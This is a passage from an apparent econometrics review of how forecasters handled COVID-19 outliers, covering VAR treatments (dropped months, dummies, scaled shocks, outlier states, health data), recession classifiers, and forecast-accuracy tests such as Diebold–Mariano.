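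These results cover at most eleven months, and no single method did well throughout. To choose the right method in March 2020, a forecaster would have had to know which variables were about to move outside their past range and which the government would protect. That depended on lockdowns and the furlough scheme, and none of the 131 series contained information about either.

### A tree model that gives extreme months their own branch

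*Nowcasting in a Pandemic using Non-Parametric Mixed Frequency VARs* (Huber, Koop and colleagues, 2020) replaces the linear equations of a vector autoregression (VAR) with Bayesian additive regression trees to express uncertainty. Each equation is the sum of 250 small trees, and prior assumptions keep any one tree from explaining much. The paper uses the model to nowcast output in Germany, Spain, France and Italy from 2011 to the second quarter of 2020, accounting for publication delays and later revisions.

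They illustrate the treatment of outliers with a single tree for Germany. When they add the first half of 2020 to the data, the tree gains a new first split, based on whether industrial production fell by more than 17 percent in the previous month. Six months, which they identify as those of the pandemic, go down one branch, and all the others go down the second, where the tree is the same as before. In a linear model, by contrast, a few extreme months can change every coefficient.

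A branch with so few months says little about what comes next, and the model's uncertainty grows accordingly. Before seeing the data, the model gives the value in each leaf a standard deviation of

$$\sigma_\mu=\frac{\max y-\min y}{4\sqrt{250}}.$$

Summing 250 trees multiplies this by $\sqrt{250}$, so the standard deviation of the whole forecast is a quarter of the range of the data. That is 1 point if growth has varied over a range of 4 points, but 5 points once an extreme quarter widens the range to 20. In ordinary months there are enough data to override this starting assumption, but the pandemic branch has too few observations.

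The table shows the nowcasts made with data for the last month of each quarter. The log score is the sum, over all quarters, of the logarithm of the probability density that the model gave to the actual outcome. A higher (less negative) score is better.

| Country | Typical error, trees | Typical error, linear VAR | Log score, trees | Log score, linear VAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1.61 | 1.00 | −86 | −144 |
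| Spain | 2.81 | 2.96 | −368 | −682 |
| France | 2.06 | 1.50 | −753 | −1,142 |
| Italy | 1.76 | 1.56 | −314 | −593 |

Three nowcasts per quarter for four countries give twelve comparisons. The tree model had the better log score in all twelve but the larger typical error in eight, whereas before 2020 it had the smaller error in ten. During the pandemic, then, its estimates of how far output had fallen were usually less accurate, but its distributions better reflected the uncertainty. They were still much too narrow. The variance of the model's standardised errors, which should be 1, was between 5 and 40 over the full period.

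Huber and colleagues also added two direct measures of the pandemic, new infections and Google's data on people's movements, and set both to zero for all years before 2020. With these measures, the log score for the nowcast made in the first month of the second quarter rose from −350 to −4 in Germany and from −1,919 to −9 in France. If the French forecast distribution had been normal, a score of −1,919 would mean that the outcome was about 60 standard deviations from the centre.

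Huber and colleagues explain that the new variables act like an extra constant that is free to move from January 2020, which widens the distribution. The improvement is therefore not clear evidence that measuring the cause helped. The variables in effect indicated that something new was happening, but not how much damage it would do.

### The dispute over point forecasts

It is fair to ask whether anyone should publish a single number when a model shows little more than that the outcome is very uncertain. Two groups debated this for epidemic forecasts in the *International Journal of Forecasting*.

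In *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner listed predictions that had been badly wrong. For example, New York's governor had cited projections that the state might need up to 140,000 hospital beds, but on 10 April about 18,600 people were in hospital with the virus. Ioannidis and his co-authors blamed poor data, wrong assumptions, groupthink and selective reporting, among other causes. They considered the errors harmful as well as embarrassing, because governments had based lockdowns on such forecasts.

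Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo replied in *On single point forecasts for fat-tailed variables* that such failures were to be expected and had little bearing on policy. In earlier work, Cirillo and Taleb had examined 72 major epidemics of the past 2,500 years and found that deaths have an extremely heavy tail. A simple version is the Pareto distribution, in which an epidemic that has passed $u$ deaths goes on to pass $x$ with probability

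$$P(X>x\mid X>u)=\left(\frac{u}{x}\right)^{\alpha},\qquad\text{with mean}\quad E[X\mid X>u]=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\,u\quad\text{if }\alpha>1.$$

The mean is infinite if $\alpha$ is 1 or less, and Cirillo and Taleb estimated a value below 1. The true mean is finite because deaths cannot exceed the world's population, but it depends almost entirely on catastrophes that the record barely contains.

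For an epidemic that has already killed a million people, the expected final toll is 3 million if $\alpha=1.5$ and 11 million if $\alpha=1.1$. Data from a few dozen epidemics are not enough to tell these values apart reliably. The median toll changes little, from 1.6 to 1.9 million, but it is of little use for deciding how much to spend on preventing the worst case. On this view, a government should act early against a contagious disease because the possible losses are so lopsided, and a forecast that turns out too high does not show that the precaution was a mistake.

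Ioannidis and colleagues agreed that forecasters should carefully model whole distributions instead of point estimates. But they insisted that anyone who considers extreme outcomes for the virus must also consider them for the measures against it, including damage to health, education and the economy. The two sides therefore disagree less about statistics than about whether the harms of lockdowns are heavy-tailed too. Taleb and colleagues could answer that infections multiply, unlike most economic losses. The quick recovery of output in 2021 supports that answer, though output does not measure lost schooling or untreated illness.

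Point forecasts can also be too optimistic. In an article published on 17 March 2020, Ioannidis calculated that if 1 percent of Americans caught the virus, about 10,000 would die. He offered this as an illustration in an argument for collecting better data, but US deaths passed 10,000 within three weeks.

Economic forecasts have a milder version of the problem. Deaths in the recorded epidemics range from about a thousand to many millions, too wide a range for the average to be usable. The fall in output in the ECB's severe scenario was only about twice that in its mild one, so an average of the scenarios is usable. Someone planning a hospital system or an unemployment fund would still have needed the severe scenario more than the average.

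## Estimating models on data that include the pandemic

Anyone who estimates a model on data that include 2020 has to decide how to treat the pandemic months. Economists have left them out, given each month its own adjustment, allowed for larger shocks, or tried to measure the virus directly. These methods often give similar coefficients but very different estimates of how uncertain forecasts are.

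### How a few months can dominate the estimates

Least squares chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors, so a month whose error is 20 times the usual size counts as much as 400 ordinary months. US unemployment rose by about 10 percentage points in April 2020, roughly a hundred times its typical monthly change (Lenza and Primiceri, 2020, *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*).

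In *Modeling Macroeconomic Variations after COVID-19*, Ng (2021) shows how pandemic data distort estimates from a small VAR of US unemployment and industrial production. In estimates based on data from 1961 to 2019, the effects of a shock that raises unemployment build up, peak after eight months and then fade slowly. When Ng adds the data for 2020, which include less than a year of the pandemic, the effects become larger and lose this hump shape.

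Indexes that combine many series have the same problem. Ng's main index of economic activity would be 19 standard deviations from its average in March 2020, compared with four in the financial crisis. A standard adjustment for outliers still leaves it 13 standard deviations below average.

A made-up series shows how this happens. Suppose that a variable's growth averages zero and follows $y_t=\rho\,y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$, and that 90 ordinary months give a slope of 0.5 and a typical error of 1. Growth is zero in the last of these months, falls to −20 in the next and rebounds to 10 in the one after. The model expected 0 and then −10, so both errors are 20 times the usual size. If month $t$ gets weight $w_t$, the estimated slope is

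$$\hat\rho=\frac{\sum_t w_t\,y_{t-1}y_t}{\sum_t w_t\,y_{t-1}^2}.$$

The ordinary months add 60 to the top of the fraction and 120 to the bottom. The month of the collapse adds nothing, because growth was zero the month before. The rebound adds $-20\times10=-200$ to the top and $(-20)^2=400$ to the bottom. If all months have equal weight, the slope is $(60-200)/(120+400)=-0.27$. The rebound has made the estimated slope negative, so the model now predicts that growth will reverse rather than persist, and the typical error has risen from 1 to 2.5.

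### Leaving the months out

Dropping the two months sets their weights to zero and returns the slope to 0.5. This assumes that the pandemic added temporary noise to the data without changing how the economy normally works. Schorfheide and Song (2021), in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, recommend leaving out March to June 2020 and using all the data since. When forecasting in 2020, they ended their estimation sample in January because nobody knew when the data would become usable again.

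At the end of May 2020, their model, estimated on all the available data, predicted that output at the end of the year would be more than 40 percent below its December 2019 level. Estimated only on data up to January, it predicted a shortfall of about 20 percent. The actual shortfall was about 2 percent at most, so leaving out the months after January roughly halved the error, but the forecast was still far too low.

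One reason is that a month left out of the estimation can still affect the forecast, which starts from the latest data. In the example, the forecast for the next month is $0.5\times10=5$, although the 10 came from a month that the estimation ignored. *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility* (Carriero, Clark and colleagues, 2022) therefore also tests a version that treats extreme readings at the starting point as missing and replaces them with the model's own estimates. This helps only if the extreme readings were temporary.

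Dropping pandemic months from the sample does little harm to the coefficient estimates as long as the usual relations still hold in the other months. Decades of data already determine the slope, so losing two months out of several hundred barely reduces precision. Choosing the months by the dates of a known outside event is safer than dropping every month with a large error, which would also remove ordinary recessions.

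Dropping the two pandemic months makes the stated uncertainty too small. The typical error returns to 1, and the 95 percent interval for next month runs from 3 to 7, even though the last two errors were both 20. The model also doesn't account for the possibility of another such event. If one occurs every sixty years on average, the chance of one in the next two years is about 3 percent, but a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 puts the chance of an error of 20 at practically zero.

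### A dummy for each month

A dummy is a variable that equals 1 in one month and 0 in all others. In a VAR with dummies for the months in a set $P$,

$$y_t=c+\sum_{j\in P}d_j\,1(t=j)+A_1y_{t-1}+\dots+A_py_{t-p}+u_t,$$

where $y_t$ lists the variables, $d_j$ holds one adjustment for each of them in month $j$, and $u_t$ contains the shocks. If nothing restrains $d_j$, it fits its month perfectly, and the month has no influence on the other coefficients. Free dummies therefore give the same slopes as dropping the months from the estimation.

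Cascaldi-Garcia (2023), in *Pandemic Priors*, restrains the dummies with a prior, an assumption about which values are likely before one looks at the data. The prior is centred on zero, and its width depends on a number $\phi$. An earlier version, Cascaldi-Garcia (2022), had left the dummies almost free. For a single variable, the estimates minimise

$$\sum_t\left(y_t-\rho y_{t-1}-d_t\right)^2+\phi^2\sum_{t\in P}d_t^2,$$

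where $d_t$ is zero outside the pandemic months. For any given slope, the best dummy absorbs a share $1/(1+\phi^2)$ of its month's error. Substituting this back in leaves each pandemic month with a weight of

$$w_t=\frac{\phi^2}{1+\phi^2}.$$

The dummies absorb everything when $\phi$ is close to zero and less as it rises, so at very large values the pandemic months count like any others. In the example, a $\phi$ of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.04 and a slope of 0.39, while a $\phi$ of 0.05 gives a weight of about 0.0025 and a slope of 0.49.

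Cascaldi-Garcia tries a range of values and keeps the one that makes the observed data most probable. For eight monthly US series from 1975 to 2022, with dummies for March to August 2020, the best value is 0.05, which gives the data from those six months almost no weight.

The six months are about 1 percent of the sample, but they affect the answers to policy questions. Cascaldi-Garcia estimates the effect of a rise in the excess bond premium, the part of corporate bond yields that default risk does not explain. Employment falls by about 0.15 percent within two months if the model has no dummies for the six months, but takes about nine months to fall that far if it includes them. A central bank relying on the first estimate would expect the job losses much too soon.

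Using dummies means assuming that the pandemic pushed each variable up or down for a few months, after which the old relations resumed. Dummies provide no information about the size of future shocks, so the forecast intervals are narrow again. Carriero and colleagues tested almost unrestrained dummies for every month from March 2020 onwards. The point forecasts were comparable to those of their preferred models, but the intervals were much narrower, even narrower than when outliers were treated as missing.

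### Larger shocks for a while

Lenza and Primiceri keep the pandemic months and assume that ordinary shocks became much larger for a time:

$$y_t=C+B_1y_{t-1}+\dots+B_py_{t-p}+s_t\varepsilon_t.$$

The factor $s_t$ is 1 before March 2020. March, April and May each have their own factor, and after that it declines towards 1. For $k$ months after May,

$$s_{\text{May}+k}=1+(s_{\text{May}}-1)\,\eta^k.$$

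Dividing the whole equation by $s_t$ makes the variance of the shocks equal again, so ordinary estimation methods work. This weights each month by $1/s_t^2$. Lenza and Primiceri estimate $s_t$ at about 17 for March 2020, 70 for April and 20 for May, so April gets about 1/4,900 of the weight of an ordinary month. The impulse responses, which trace the effects of a shock over the following months, are very similar to those estimated without the three months. If the three months get full weight, the responses explode.

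The methods differ in how they treat the future. Lenza and Primiceri could not estimate from data up to May 2020 how quickly the shocks would shrink, so they had to rely on a prior for $\eta$ centred on 0.8. With a factor of 20 in May, that implies a factor of 16 in June and still 2.3 a year later.

In the example, both pandemic errors are 20 times the usual size, so a natural choice is $s=20$ for both months. If the factor starts to decline immediately afterward with $\eta=0.8$, it is $1+19\times0.8=16.2$ in the next month. The intervals below leave out uncertainty about the slope.

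| Treatment of the two months | Estimated slope | Forecast for next month | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep as ordinary data | −0.27 | −2.7 | −7.6 to 2.2 |
| Drop, or use free dummies | 0.50 | 5.0 | 3.0 to 7.0 |
| Dummies with $\phi=0.2$ | 0.39 | 3.9 | 1.6 to 6.1 |
| Dummies with $\phi=0.05$ | 0.49 | 4.9 | 3.0 to 6.9 |
| Scale the shocks by 20, then let the factor decline | 0.49 | 4.9 | −27 to 37 |

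Scaling by 20 and setting $\phi$ to 0.05 give the same slope because they imply almost the same total standard deviation. With $\phi=0.05$, the prior for a dummy has a standard deviation of 20. Adding an ordinary shock with a standard deviation of 1 brings the total to $\sqrt{401}$, or about 20, the same as under the scaling.

The same equivalence holds in a full VAR. With a single $\phi$ for all variables, the prior on the dummies implies a common increase in variance, as Lenza and Primiceri's scaling does. Cascaldi-Garcia argues that dummies are more flexible, because Lenza and Primiceri multiply the shocks to every variable by the same factor. That is a fair criticism of the scaling, since the S&P 500 fell 19 percent in March 2020, about as much as in October 2008, but it also applies to dummies with a single $\phi$. The two methods differ in that Lenza and Primiceri estimate a factor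 for each month and carry the extra variance into the forecasts.

Lenza and Primiceri show the effect with a forecast made in June 2020. They took the consensus path for unemployment, 9 percent at the end of 2020 and 7 percent a year later, and forecast the other variables along that path. Dropping the pandemic months made the short-term forecasts for consumption implausibly precise, while scaling gave much wider forecast ranges and a faster rebound. They concluded at first that dropping the data "vastly underestimates" uncertainty. In the published version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (Lenza and Primiceri, 2022), they write only that it may underestimate uncertainty.

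### Letting the model find the outliers

The methods so far require someone to tell the model when the pandemic happened. Carriero and colleagues let the model estimate which months are outliers, and for which variables. They start from stochastic volatility, a standard way of letting the size of shocks change over time. For variable $j$, the variance $\lambda_{jt}$ follows

$$\ln\lambda_{jt}=\ln\lambda_{j,t-1}+e_{jt}.$$

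With this equation, the best forecast of future volatility is always its current level, so a single wild month makes the model expect wild months for years. Carriero and colleagues therefore add two multipliers that last only one month. Leaving aside the links between variables, the shock becomes

$$v_{jt}=\sqrt{\lambda_{jt}}\;o_{jt}\,q_{jt}\,\varepsilon_{jt}.$$

The outlier state $o_{jt}$ is normally 1, but with a small probability it jumps to a value between 2 and 20. Under their prior, this happens to each variable once every ten years on average. The multiplier $q_{jt}$ produces fat tails, meaning that moderately large shocks are more common than under a normal distribution. They also estimate a simpler version without $q_{jt}$.

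In their estimates for payroll growth, the typical error before the pandemic was below 10 percentage points at an annual rate. With stochastic volatility alone, it rose to nearly 60 in April 2020 and was still around 20 in September, and the model treated each level as persistent. Adding the multipliers raised the April figure to about 90, but the persistent part peaked at about 12.

This approach treats the pandemic as an extreme case of the outliers that occur from time to time, so its forecasts allow for future ones. Its weak point is the assumption that outliers occur independently across months and variables. In the spring of 2020, many variables were extreme together for several months in a row. Carriero and colleagues also tried a version with one outlier state shared by all variables, but they found practically no outliers before the pandemic with it, and it had no advantage.

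### Adding health data

Ng argues that the pandemic was not an economic shock at all. A VAR with two variables normally has two shocks, but in 2020 the virus added a third, which the estimates mix up with the others. The remedy is to add a measure of the epidemic to the equation:

$$Y_t=\alpha+\delta\,1(t>T_0)+\sum_{i=1}^{p}A_iY_{t-i}+\sum_{i=0}^{q}\beta_i\,v_{t-i}+Be_t,\qquad v_t=\ln\frac{V_t}{V_{t-1}}.$$

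$V_t$ is the number of new cases, hospital admissions or deaths in month $t$, $e_t$ contains the economic shocks and $T_0$ is February 2020. The coefficients $\beta_i$ absorb the effects of the virus, and $\delta$ allows for a change in the average since the pandemic began.

With these controls, the response to an unemployment shock regains its hump shape. The estimated unemployment shock for April 2020 shrinks from 9.6 to 0.25, so the virus accounts for nearly all of that month's rise in the model. A Covid shock has much larger but shorter-lived effects than an ordinary one. Unemployment returns to normal after about a year, and the effect on industrial production is statistically significant for only two months.

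These results are weaker evidence that case numbers capture the cause than they appear to be. Recorded US cases went from 16 in February to almost 197,000 in March, so $v_t$ was 9.4 in March, and it was never above 1.5 after that. With two lags in the equation, the 9.4 appears as $v_t$ in March, $v_{t-1}$ in April and $v_{t-2}$ in May, so the three coefficients can work much like dummies for those months. For hospital admissions, the March figure also depends on an assumption, because February had none and Ng had to put in one.

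Spikes this large can also change the statistical properties of a model's estimates. Davis and Ng (2022), in *Time Series Estimation of the Dynamic Effects of Disaster-Type Shocks*, show that least-squares estimates of a VAR still converge to the right values when one of the shocks has infinite variance, provided its influence on the other variables is suitably limited. But the usual large-sample theory does not apply to these estimates.

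Forecasting with this method requires a separate forecast of the epidemic. As an alternative, Ng includes $v_t$ as a third variable in the VAR, which gives similar responses to economic shocks. The VAR then also forecasts the epidemic, but it is estimated on data from only one epidemic.

### How the forecasts compared

During the collapse, none of the statistical remedies gave good point forecasts. Using data up to April 2020, Carriero and colleagues forecast payroll growth in May. Their model with constant variance predicted an annual rate of −136 percent, or a fall of about 11 percent in one month. The forecast was less extreme with stochastic volatility, at −18 percent, and in the version with both multipliers, at −20 percent, but payrolls grew by about 2 percent that month, roughly 24 percent at an annual rate.

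By early 2021, the treatment of pandemic data hardly mattered for point forecasts. Schorfheide and Song compared four treatments in January and July of that year: keeping all the data, ending the sample in January 2020, dropping March to June 2020, and scaling the shocks. The first three gave nearly identical forecasts for output, unemployment and inflation. Scaling gave slightly different output forecasts, which were more accurate in January.

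The intervals differed much more. They were narrowest with the sample that ended in January 2020, a little wider with only four months dropped, wider again with all the data, and widest with scaling. Schorfheide and Song consider the scaled intervals for output unreasonably wide, because the estimated factor declined too slowly. On this evidence, they prefer dropping the four months.

But their own intervals were sometimes too narrow. Unemployment fell faster than the 90 percent interval of their July 2020 forecast allowed, and their December forecast missed the strength of consumption in the second quarter of 2021. Both forecasts came from the sample ending in January 2020, which gives the narrowest intervals. Seventeen months of overlapping forecasts are too few to establish the right width, and the calmer months that followed January 2021 do not make a wide interval at that time unreasonable.

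Carriero and colleagues compare the models by log score. From March 2020 to February 2021, the model with only the outlier state did best, followed by the one with both multipliers. Treating outliers as missing scored about 950 points below ordinary stochastic volatility. Nearly all of the gain over ordinary stochastic volatility came from March to June 2020, so it depends heavily on whether one counts those months.

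Tests on older data are more informative about everyday use. In forecasts made from 1975 to 2017, the model with both multipliers was about as accurate on average as ordinary stochastic volatility, but its forecast distributions were 2 to 6 percent better a year ahead and up to 15 percent better two years ahead. The benefit was largest for personal income, which has regularly had outliers. In the calm years from 1985 to 2007, ordinary stochastic volatility fitted best.

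There is less evidence on whether dummies improve forecasts. With data up to December 2022, Cascaldi-Garcia's model predicted that unemployment would reach about 4.5 percent by the end of 2023 without dummies and about 4 percent with them. The actual figure was just under 4 percent. The model also predicted falling employment without dummies and almost no change with them, but employment grew by more than 1 percent. These results cover only one forecast date. The 2024 revision of *Pandemic Priors* adds an out-of-sample comparison and reports that its method forecasts more accurately than alternative methods.

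### Whether the treatment still matters

New data reduce the influence of the pandemic months very slowly. In the example, if the two extreme months counted in full, the slope would still be 0.21 with 60 years of ordinary data instead of 90 months. Getting it back to 0.45 would take 5,700 ordinary months, or 475 years. Mnasri, Dionne and colleagues (2025) likewise report in *COVID-19, US macroeconomic tail risk, and inflation forecasts* that including the extreme observations substantially distorts the coefficients and out-of-sample forecasts of standard VARs.

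It is harder to tell whether the coefficients themselves have changed. Carriero and colleagues re-estimated their models every month from January 2020 to March 2021 and compared each change with the coefficient's initial uncertainty. In the model with constant variance, some coefficients changed a lot, especially those for economic activity. In the models with outlier states, most hardly changed, apart from the intercepts of some variables. The outliers therefore caused much of the apparent change in ordinary VARs.

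This is reassuring only for the first year, because the data end before most of the inflation surge. Carriero and colleagues considered their sample too short for a formal test. The changes in the intercepts also matter because they may be location shifts.

By late 2026, forecasters had more than six years of data from after June 2020. A forecaster can now reduce the weight of the extreme months and then test whether the coefficients differ before and after them. If those months keep their full weight, the outliers may produce a false break in the test or hide a real one. If the coefficients did change, dropping the four extreme months is not enough, and the forecaster also has to choose how much pre-pandemic data to use.

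### Keeping, dropping or relabelling the recession months

Recession classifiers need a different approach because the outcome is either 0 or 1. April 2020 would count as one recession month whether the economy had lost 1 percent of its jobs or 14 percent. March and April 2020 are only 2 of the 124 recession months since 1948, so they have little influence on the estimates as outcomes.

The extreme values are in the indicators. The estimated weights of a logit satisfy

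$$\sum_t(y_t-p_t)\,x_{t-h}=0,$$

so each month's pull on the weights is its error, $y_t-p_t$, times its indicators. Suppose a model uses the previous month's job growth $g$, in percent, and that the weighted sum is $-3-5g$ (made-up numbers). For May 2020, $g$ was about −13.6, so the sum is 65 and the probability of recession is practically 100 percent. But NBER counts May as expansion. This one month lowers the log-likelihood by 65, whereas a recession month to which the model gave a 5 percent chance lowers it by only 3. To avoid such a penalty, the estimation will shrink the weight on job growth.

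The most harmful month for this model is therefore May, which is not a recession month, so dropping March and April would not fix the problem. A model that looks twelve months ahead has the same problem with April 2021. The forecaster should drop the months whose indicators date from the spring of 2020, or limit how extreme an indicator can be. Billakanti and Shin convert every indicator to 0 or 1, which limits extremes automatically. A model based only on the term spread does not have this problem, because the spread was never extreme.

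The right label for March and April 2020 depends on what the probability is supposed to mean. If the aim is to recognise any recession as it happens, both months should stay labelled as recession months, because the economy was in recession and falling employment was a correct sign of it.

If the aim is to estimate the risk of a recession from economic causes, the correct label for the pandemic months is unknown, because nobody observed whether a recession would have occurred without the pandemic. Labeling them as a recession would count the 2019 yield curve inversion as a success, and labeling them as no recession would count it as a false alarm. A compromise would be to label each of these months with the model's own probability, $p_t$. The month's error is then $p_t-p_t=0$, so it does not affect the weights, which is the same as dropping the month.

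Dropping the pandemic months is therefore the better choice for this purpose, but the gap should be longer than the two months of recession, because the expansion that began in May 2020 was also largely due to the pandemic. A reasonable gap might run from March 2020 to the middle of 2021, and the forecaster can check whether a different end date changes the results. The resulting probability excludes the risk of a pandemic.

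Automatic rules for removing outliers are risky here. Cascaldi-Garcia's test for months that need dummies flags only the pandemic, but its value also drops around the recessions of 1980 and 2008. A slightly looser rule could delete ordinary recessions, which a classifier has to learn from.

### Choosing a treatment

| Purpose | Suitable treatment | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the effects of ordinary economic shocks | Drop March to June 2020, or use dummies | Test for a change in the coefficients after June 2020 |
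| Point forecasts in normal times | Drop the months, or use dummies | An extreme latest reading still affects the forecast |
| Forecast intervals during a shock and soon after | Scale up the shocks and let the factor decline | The width depends on a rate of decline that early data cannot reveal |
| Forecast intervals in normal times, especially a year or more ahead | Stochastic volatility with an outlier state | The model assumes that outliers come independently |
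| Separating the effects of the virus from those of economic shocks | Add health data | Forecasts need a path for the epidemic |
| Recognising a recession from any cause | Keep March and April 2020 as recession months and limit extreme indicators | The months just after the trough can distort the weights |
| Estimating the risk of a recession from economic causes | Drop the months whose outcome the pandemic determined | Add the pandemic hazard to get the total risk |

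## Judging forecasts over a period that contains the shock

Two months of extreme errors can decide which of two models looks better over five years. Suppose that model A's forecasts are off by 1 in each of 58 ordinary months and by 10 in each of two pandemic months. Model B's are off by 1.2 in the ordinary months and by 8 in the other two. Their mean squared errors are

$$\text{A:}\ \frac{58\times1^2+2\times10^2}{60}=4.3,\qquad \text{B:}\ \frac{58\times1.2^2+2\times8^2}{60}\approx3.5.$$

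B scores better overall, although A was more accurate in 58 of the 60 months. A would catch up only after another 106 ordinary months, almost nine years.

Which model is better depends on how often extreme months occur. If they make up a share $p$ of all months, the expected squared error is $1+99p$ for A and $1.44+62.56p$ for B. The errors are equal when $p$ is about 1.2 percent, or two extreme months every 14 years. In the sample $p$ is 3.3 percent, which corresponds to a pandemic every five years. Marani, Katul and colleagues estimated the annual probability of a pandemic like Covid at 0.6 percent. At that rate, the expected squared errors would be about 1.1 for A and 1.5 for B, so A would be better. Financial crises also produce large errors, so a realistic $p$ is probably between the pandemic-only rate and the sample's 3.3 percent.

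### Scoring with and without the shock

The simplest precaution is to report the results both ways. Several measures applied to the same two models give different winners:

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error, all months | 4.30 | 3.53 | B |
| Mean squared error, without the two months | 1.00 | 1.44 | A |
| Mean squared error, the two months only | 100 | 64 | B |
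| Mean absolute error, all months | 1.30 | 1.43 | A |
| Median absolute error, all months | 1.00 | 1.20 | A |

The last two measures are robust losses, which give extreme errors less influence and also change which forecast is best. Suppose output has a 2 percent chance of falling by 20 and otherwise does not change. Forecasting the average, −0.4, minimises the expected squared error, but forecasting zero minimises the expected absolute error. A forecaster judged on absolute error therefore has no incentive to reflect the possible collapse in the forecast.

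Scoring recession probabilities by absolute error would be a serious mistake. If the true chance of recession is 15 percent, a forecast of zero has the lowest expected absolute error, so a classifier that never gives a warning can score better than one that reports the true probability. The Brier score does not have this problem, and no single month can add more than 1 to its sum.

Leaving out the crisis is also a problem, because that is when people most need forecasts. A finance ministry can tolerate an error of 1.2 instead of 1 in a quiet month, but an error of 10 instead of 8 in a collapse may leave an unemployment fund short of money. If the damage grows with the square of the error, it is right to give the two months their large weight, as long as the forecaster also allows for how rarely such months occur. But two months from a single event are weak evidence that B would do better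 in the next crisis.

Scoring only the crisis months is also unfair, because it leaves out false alarms. Someone who forecast a 20 percent fall in output every month would do well in April 2020 but be useless the rest of the time. Anyone who excludes months should base the dates on an outside event, as when leaving months out of estimation, and fix them before looking at the results.

### Tracing where an advantage comes from

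A cumulative error plot shows whether a model's advantage built up steadily or came from a few months. It adds up the differences in squared errors,

$$C_t=\sum_{s=1}^{t}\left(e_{A,s}^2-e_{B,s}^2\right),$$

and rises whenever B does better. If the pandemic months are the 31st and 32nd, the line in the example slides to −13 over the first 30 months, jumps to 59 and then slides back to 46. The average of 0.77 a month hides all of this.

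Siliverstovs (2021), in *Gauging the Effect of Influential Observations on Measures of Relative Forecast Accuracy*, recommends this plot and adds a second, which shows how the ratio of the two models' errors changes as periods are added one at a time, starting with those in which the models' squared errors differ least. In the example, A's mean squared error is 31 percent below B's after the 58 ordinary months. Adding one pandemic month reverses the ranking, putting A's error 7 percent above B's, and adding the other raises the gap to 22 percent.

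Siliverstovs applied both plots to nowcasts of euro area output growth from 2006 to the third quarter of 2020. The three models are the historical average, an autoregression with two lags, and a dynamic factor model, which estimates a common movement behind output and five monthly indicators. These are their mean squared errors:

| Period | Historical average | Autoregression | Factor model |
|---|---|---|---|
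| All quarters to the end of 2019 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| All quarters to the third quarter of 2020 | 5.86 | 17.94 | 2.21 |
| Expansions | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Recessions, including 2020 | 24.48 | 75.37 | 9.03 |

Through the end of 2019, the autoregression was slightly more accurate than the historical average. Adding the first three quarters of 2020 triples its error. Nearly all of the increase comes from the forecast for the third quarter, when the autoregression predicted a fall of 17.8 percent and output rose by 12.7 percent. That quarter accounts for almost 90 percent of the autoregression's total squared error over 59 quarters.

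The factor model's overall error was about 60 percent below that of the historical average, whether or not 2020 is included. Its whole advantage comes from 14 recession quarters, because it was a third worse than the historical average in expansions. It was also far from accurate in 2020, when it predicted that output would fall by 4.8 percent in the second quarter and the actual fall was 11.8 percent.

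This problem predates the pandemic. *Assessing Nowcast Accuracy of US GDP Growth in Real Time* (Siliverstovs, 2019) compares a model with 12 monthly indicators to an autoregression, using real-time data from 1985 to 2011. In nowcasts made just after the end of each quarter, the model's typical error was 22 percent smaller than the autoregression's over the full period, 3.5 percent smaller in expansions and 58 percent smaller in recessions. The 14 recession quarters, out of 107, accounted for about 90 percent of the total reduction in squared error.

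Forecast distributions also performed differently in expansions and recessions. Letting the size of shocks vary over time improved the distributions in expansions, but in recessions it worsened those for nowcasts made early in the quarter. After years of calm, the model's distributions had become too narrow for the outcomes of 2008.

Siliverstovs concludes that an average over the whole period exaggerates the benefit of a complex model in expansions and understates it in recessions, so forecasters should report results for expansions and recessions separately. This is sound advice for evaluating forecasts, but it is harder to apply when choosing a model, because the forecaster does not know at the time which phase the economy is in.

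### The Diebold–Mariano test

Economists usually check whether a difference in accuracy could be due to chance with the Diebold–Mariano test. It needs only the errors of the two forecasts and a loss function, such as the squared error. If $d_t$ is the loss of forecast A minus the loss of forecast B in period $t$, and $\bar d$ is its average over $n$ periods, the statistic is

$$DM=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\left(\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_k\right)/n}}.$$

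Here $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of $d_t$, and $\hat\gamma_k$ is its covariance with its value $k$ periods earlier. The covariances matter because forecasts made $h$ periods ahead overlap, so one surprise affects several errors in a row. A test statistic below −1.96 means A is significantly more accurate at the 5 percent level, and one above 1.96 means B is. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that the test also works for probability forecasts if a suitable score replaces the squared error.

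For small samples, researchers often multiply the statistic by

$$\sqrt{\frac{n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n}{n}}$$

and compare it with a Student's t distribution, as *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) does in a comparison of Canadian forecasts. With 60 months and a twelve-month horizon, this shrinks the statistic by 19 percent.

The test makes no assumption about how the forecasts were produced. It requires only that the loss difference be covariance stationary, according to *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020). This means that the average, variance and covariances of the loss difference stay the same over time, which they did not in 2020.

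In the two-model example, suppose that the loss difference has a mean of −0.44 and a standard deviation of 1 over the 58 ordinary months. The test statistic is then −3.4, which is strong evidence for A. Adding the two pandemic months raises the mean to 0.77, in B's favour, and the standard deviation to 6.6. The statistic becomes 0.9, which is not significant evidence for either model.

Making the pandemic errors larger would not make the result significant. If one month has a loss difference of $D$ and all others are close to zero, then

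$$\bar d=\frac{D}{n},\qquad \text{standard error}=\frac{|D|}{n}\sqrt{1-\frac1n},\qquad |DM|=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-1/n}}\approx1.$$

$D$ cancels out because the extreme month raises the standard error as much as the average. With two equally extreme months the limit is about 1.4, and with three it is about 1.7, both below 1.96.

Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2024), in *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*, prove a general version of this result. They illustrate it with a comparison that should have had a clear winner, between the median nowcast of nominal US output growth in the main survey of professional forecasters and a naive forecast of no growth.

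| Period | Typical error, survey | Typical error, no growth | Diebold–Mariano statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 to the end of 2019 | 0.37 | 1.66 | −7.27 |
| 2000 to the third quarter of 2020 | 0.59 | 3.77 | −1.92 |

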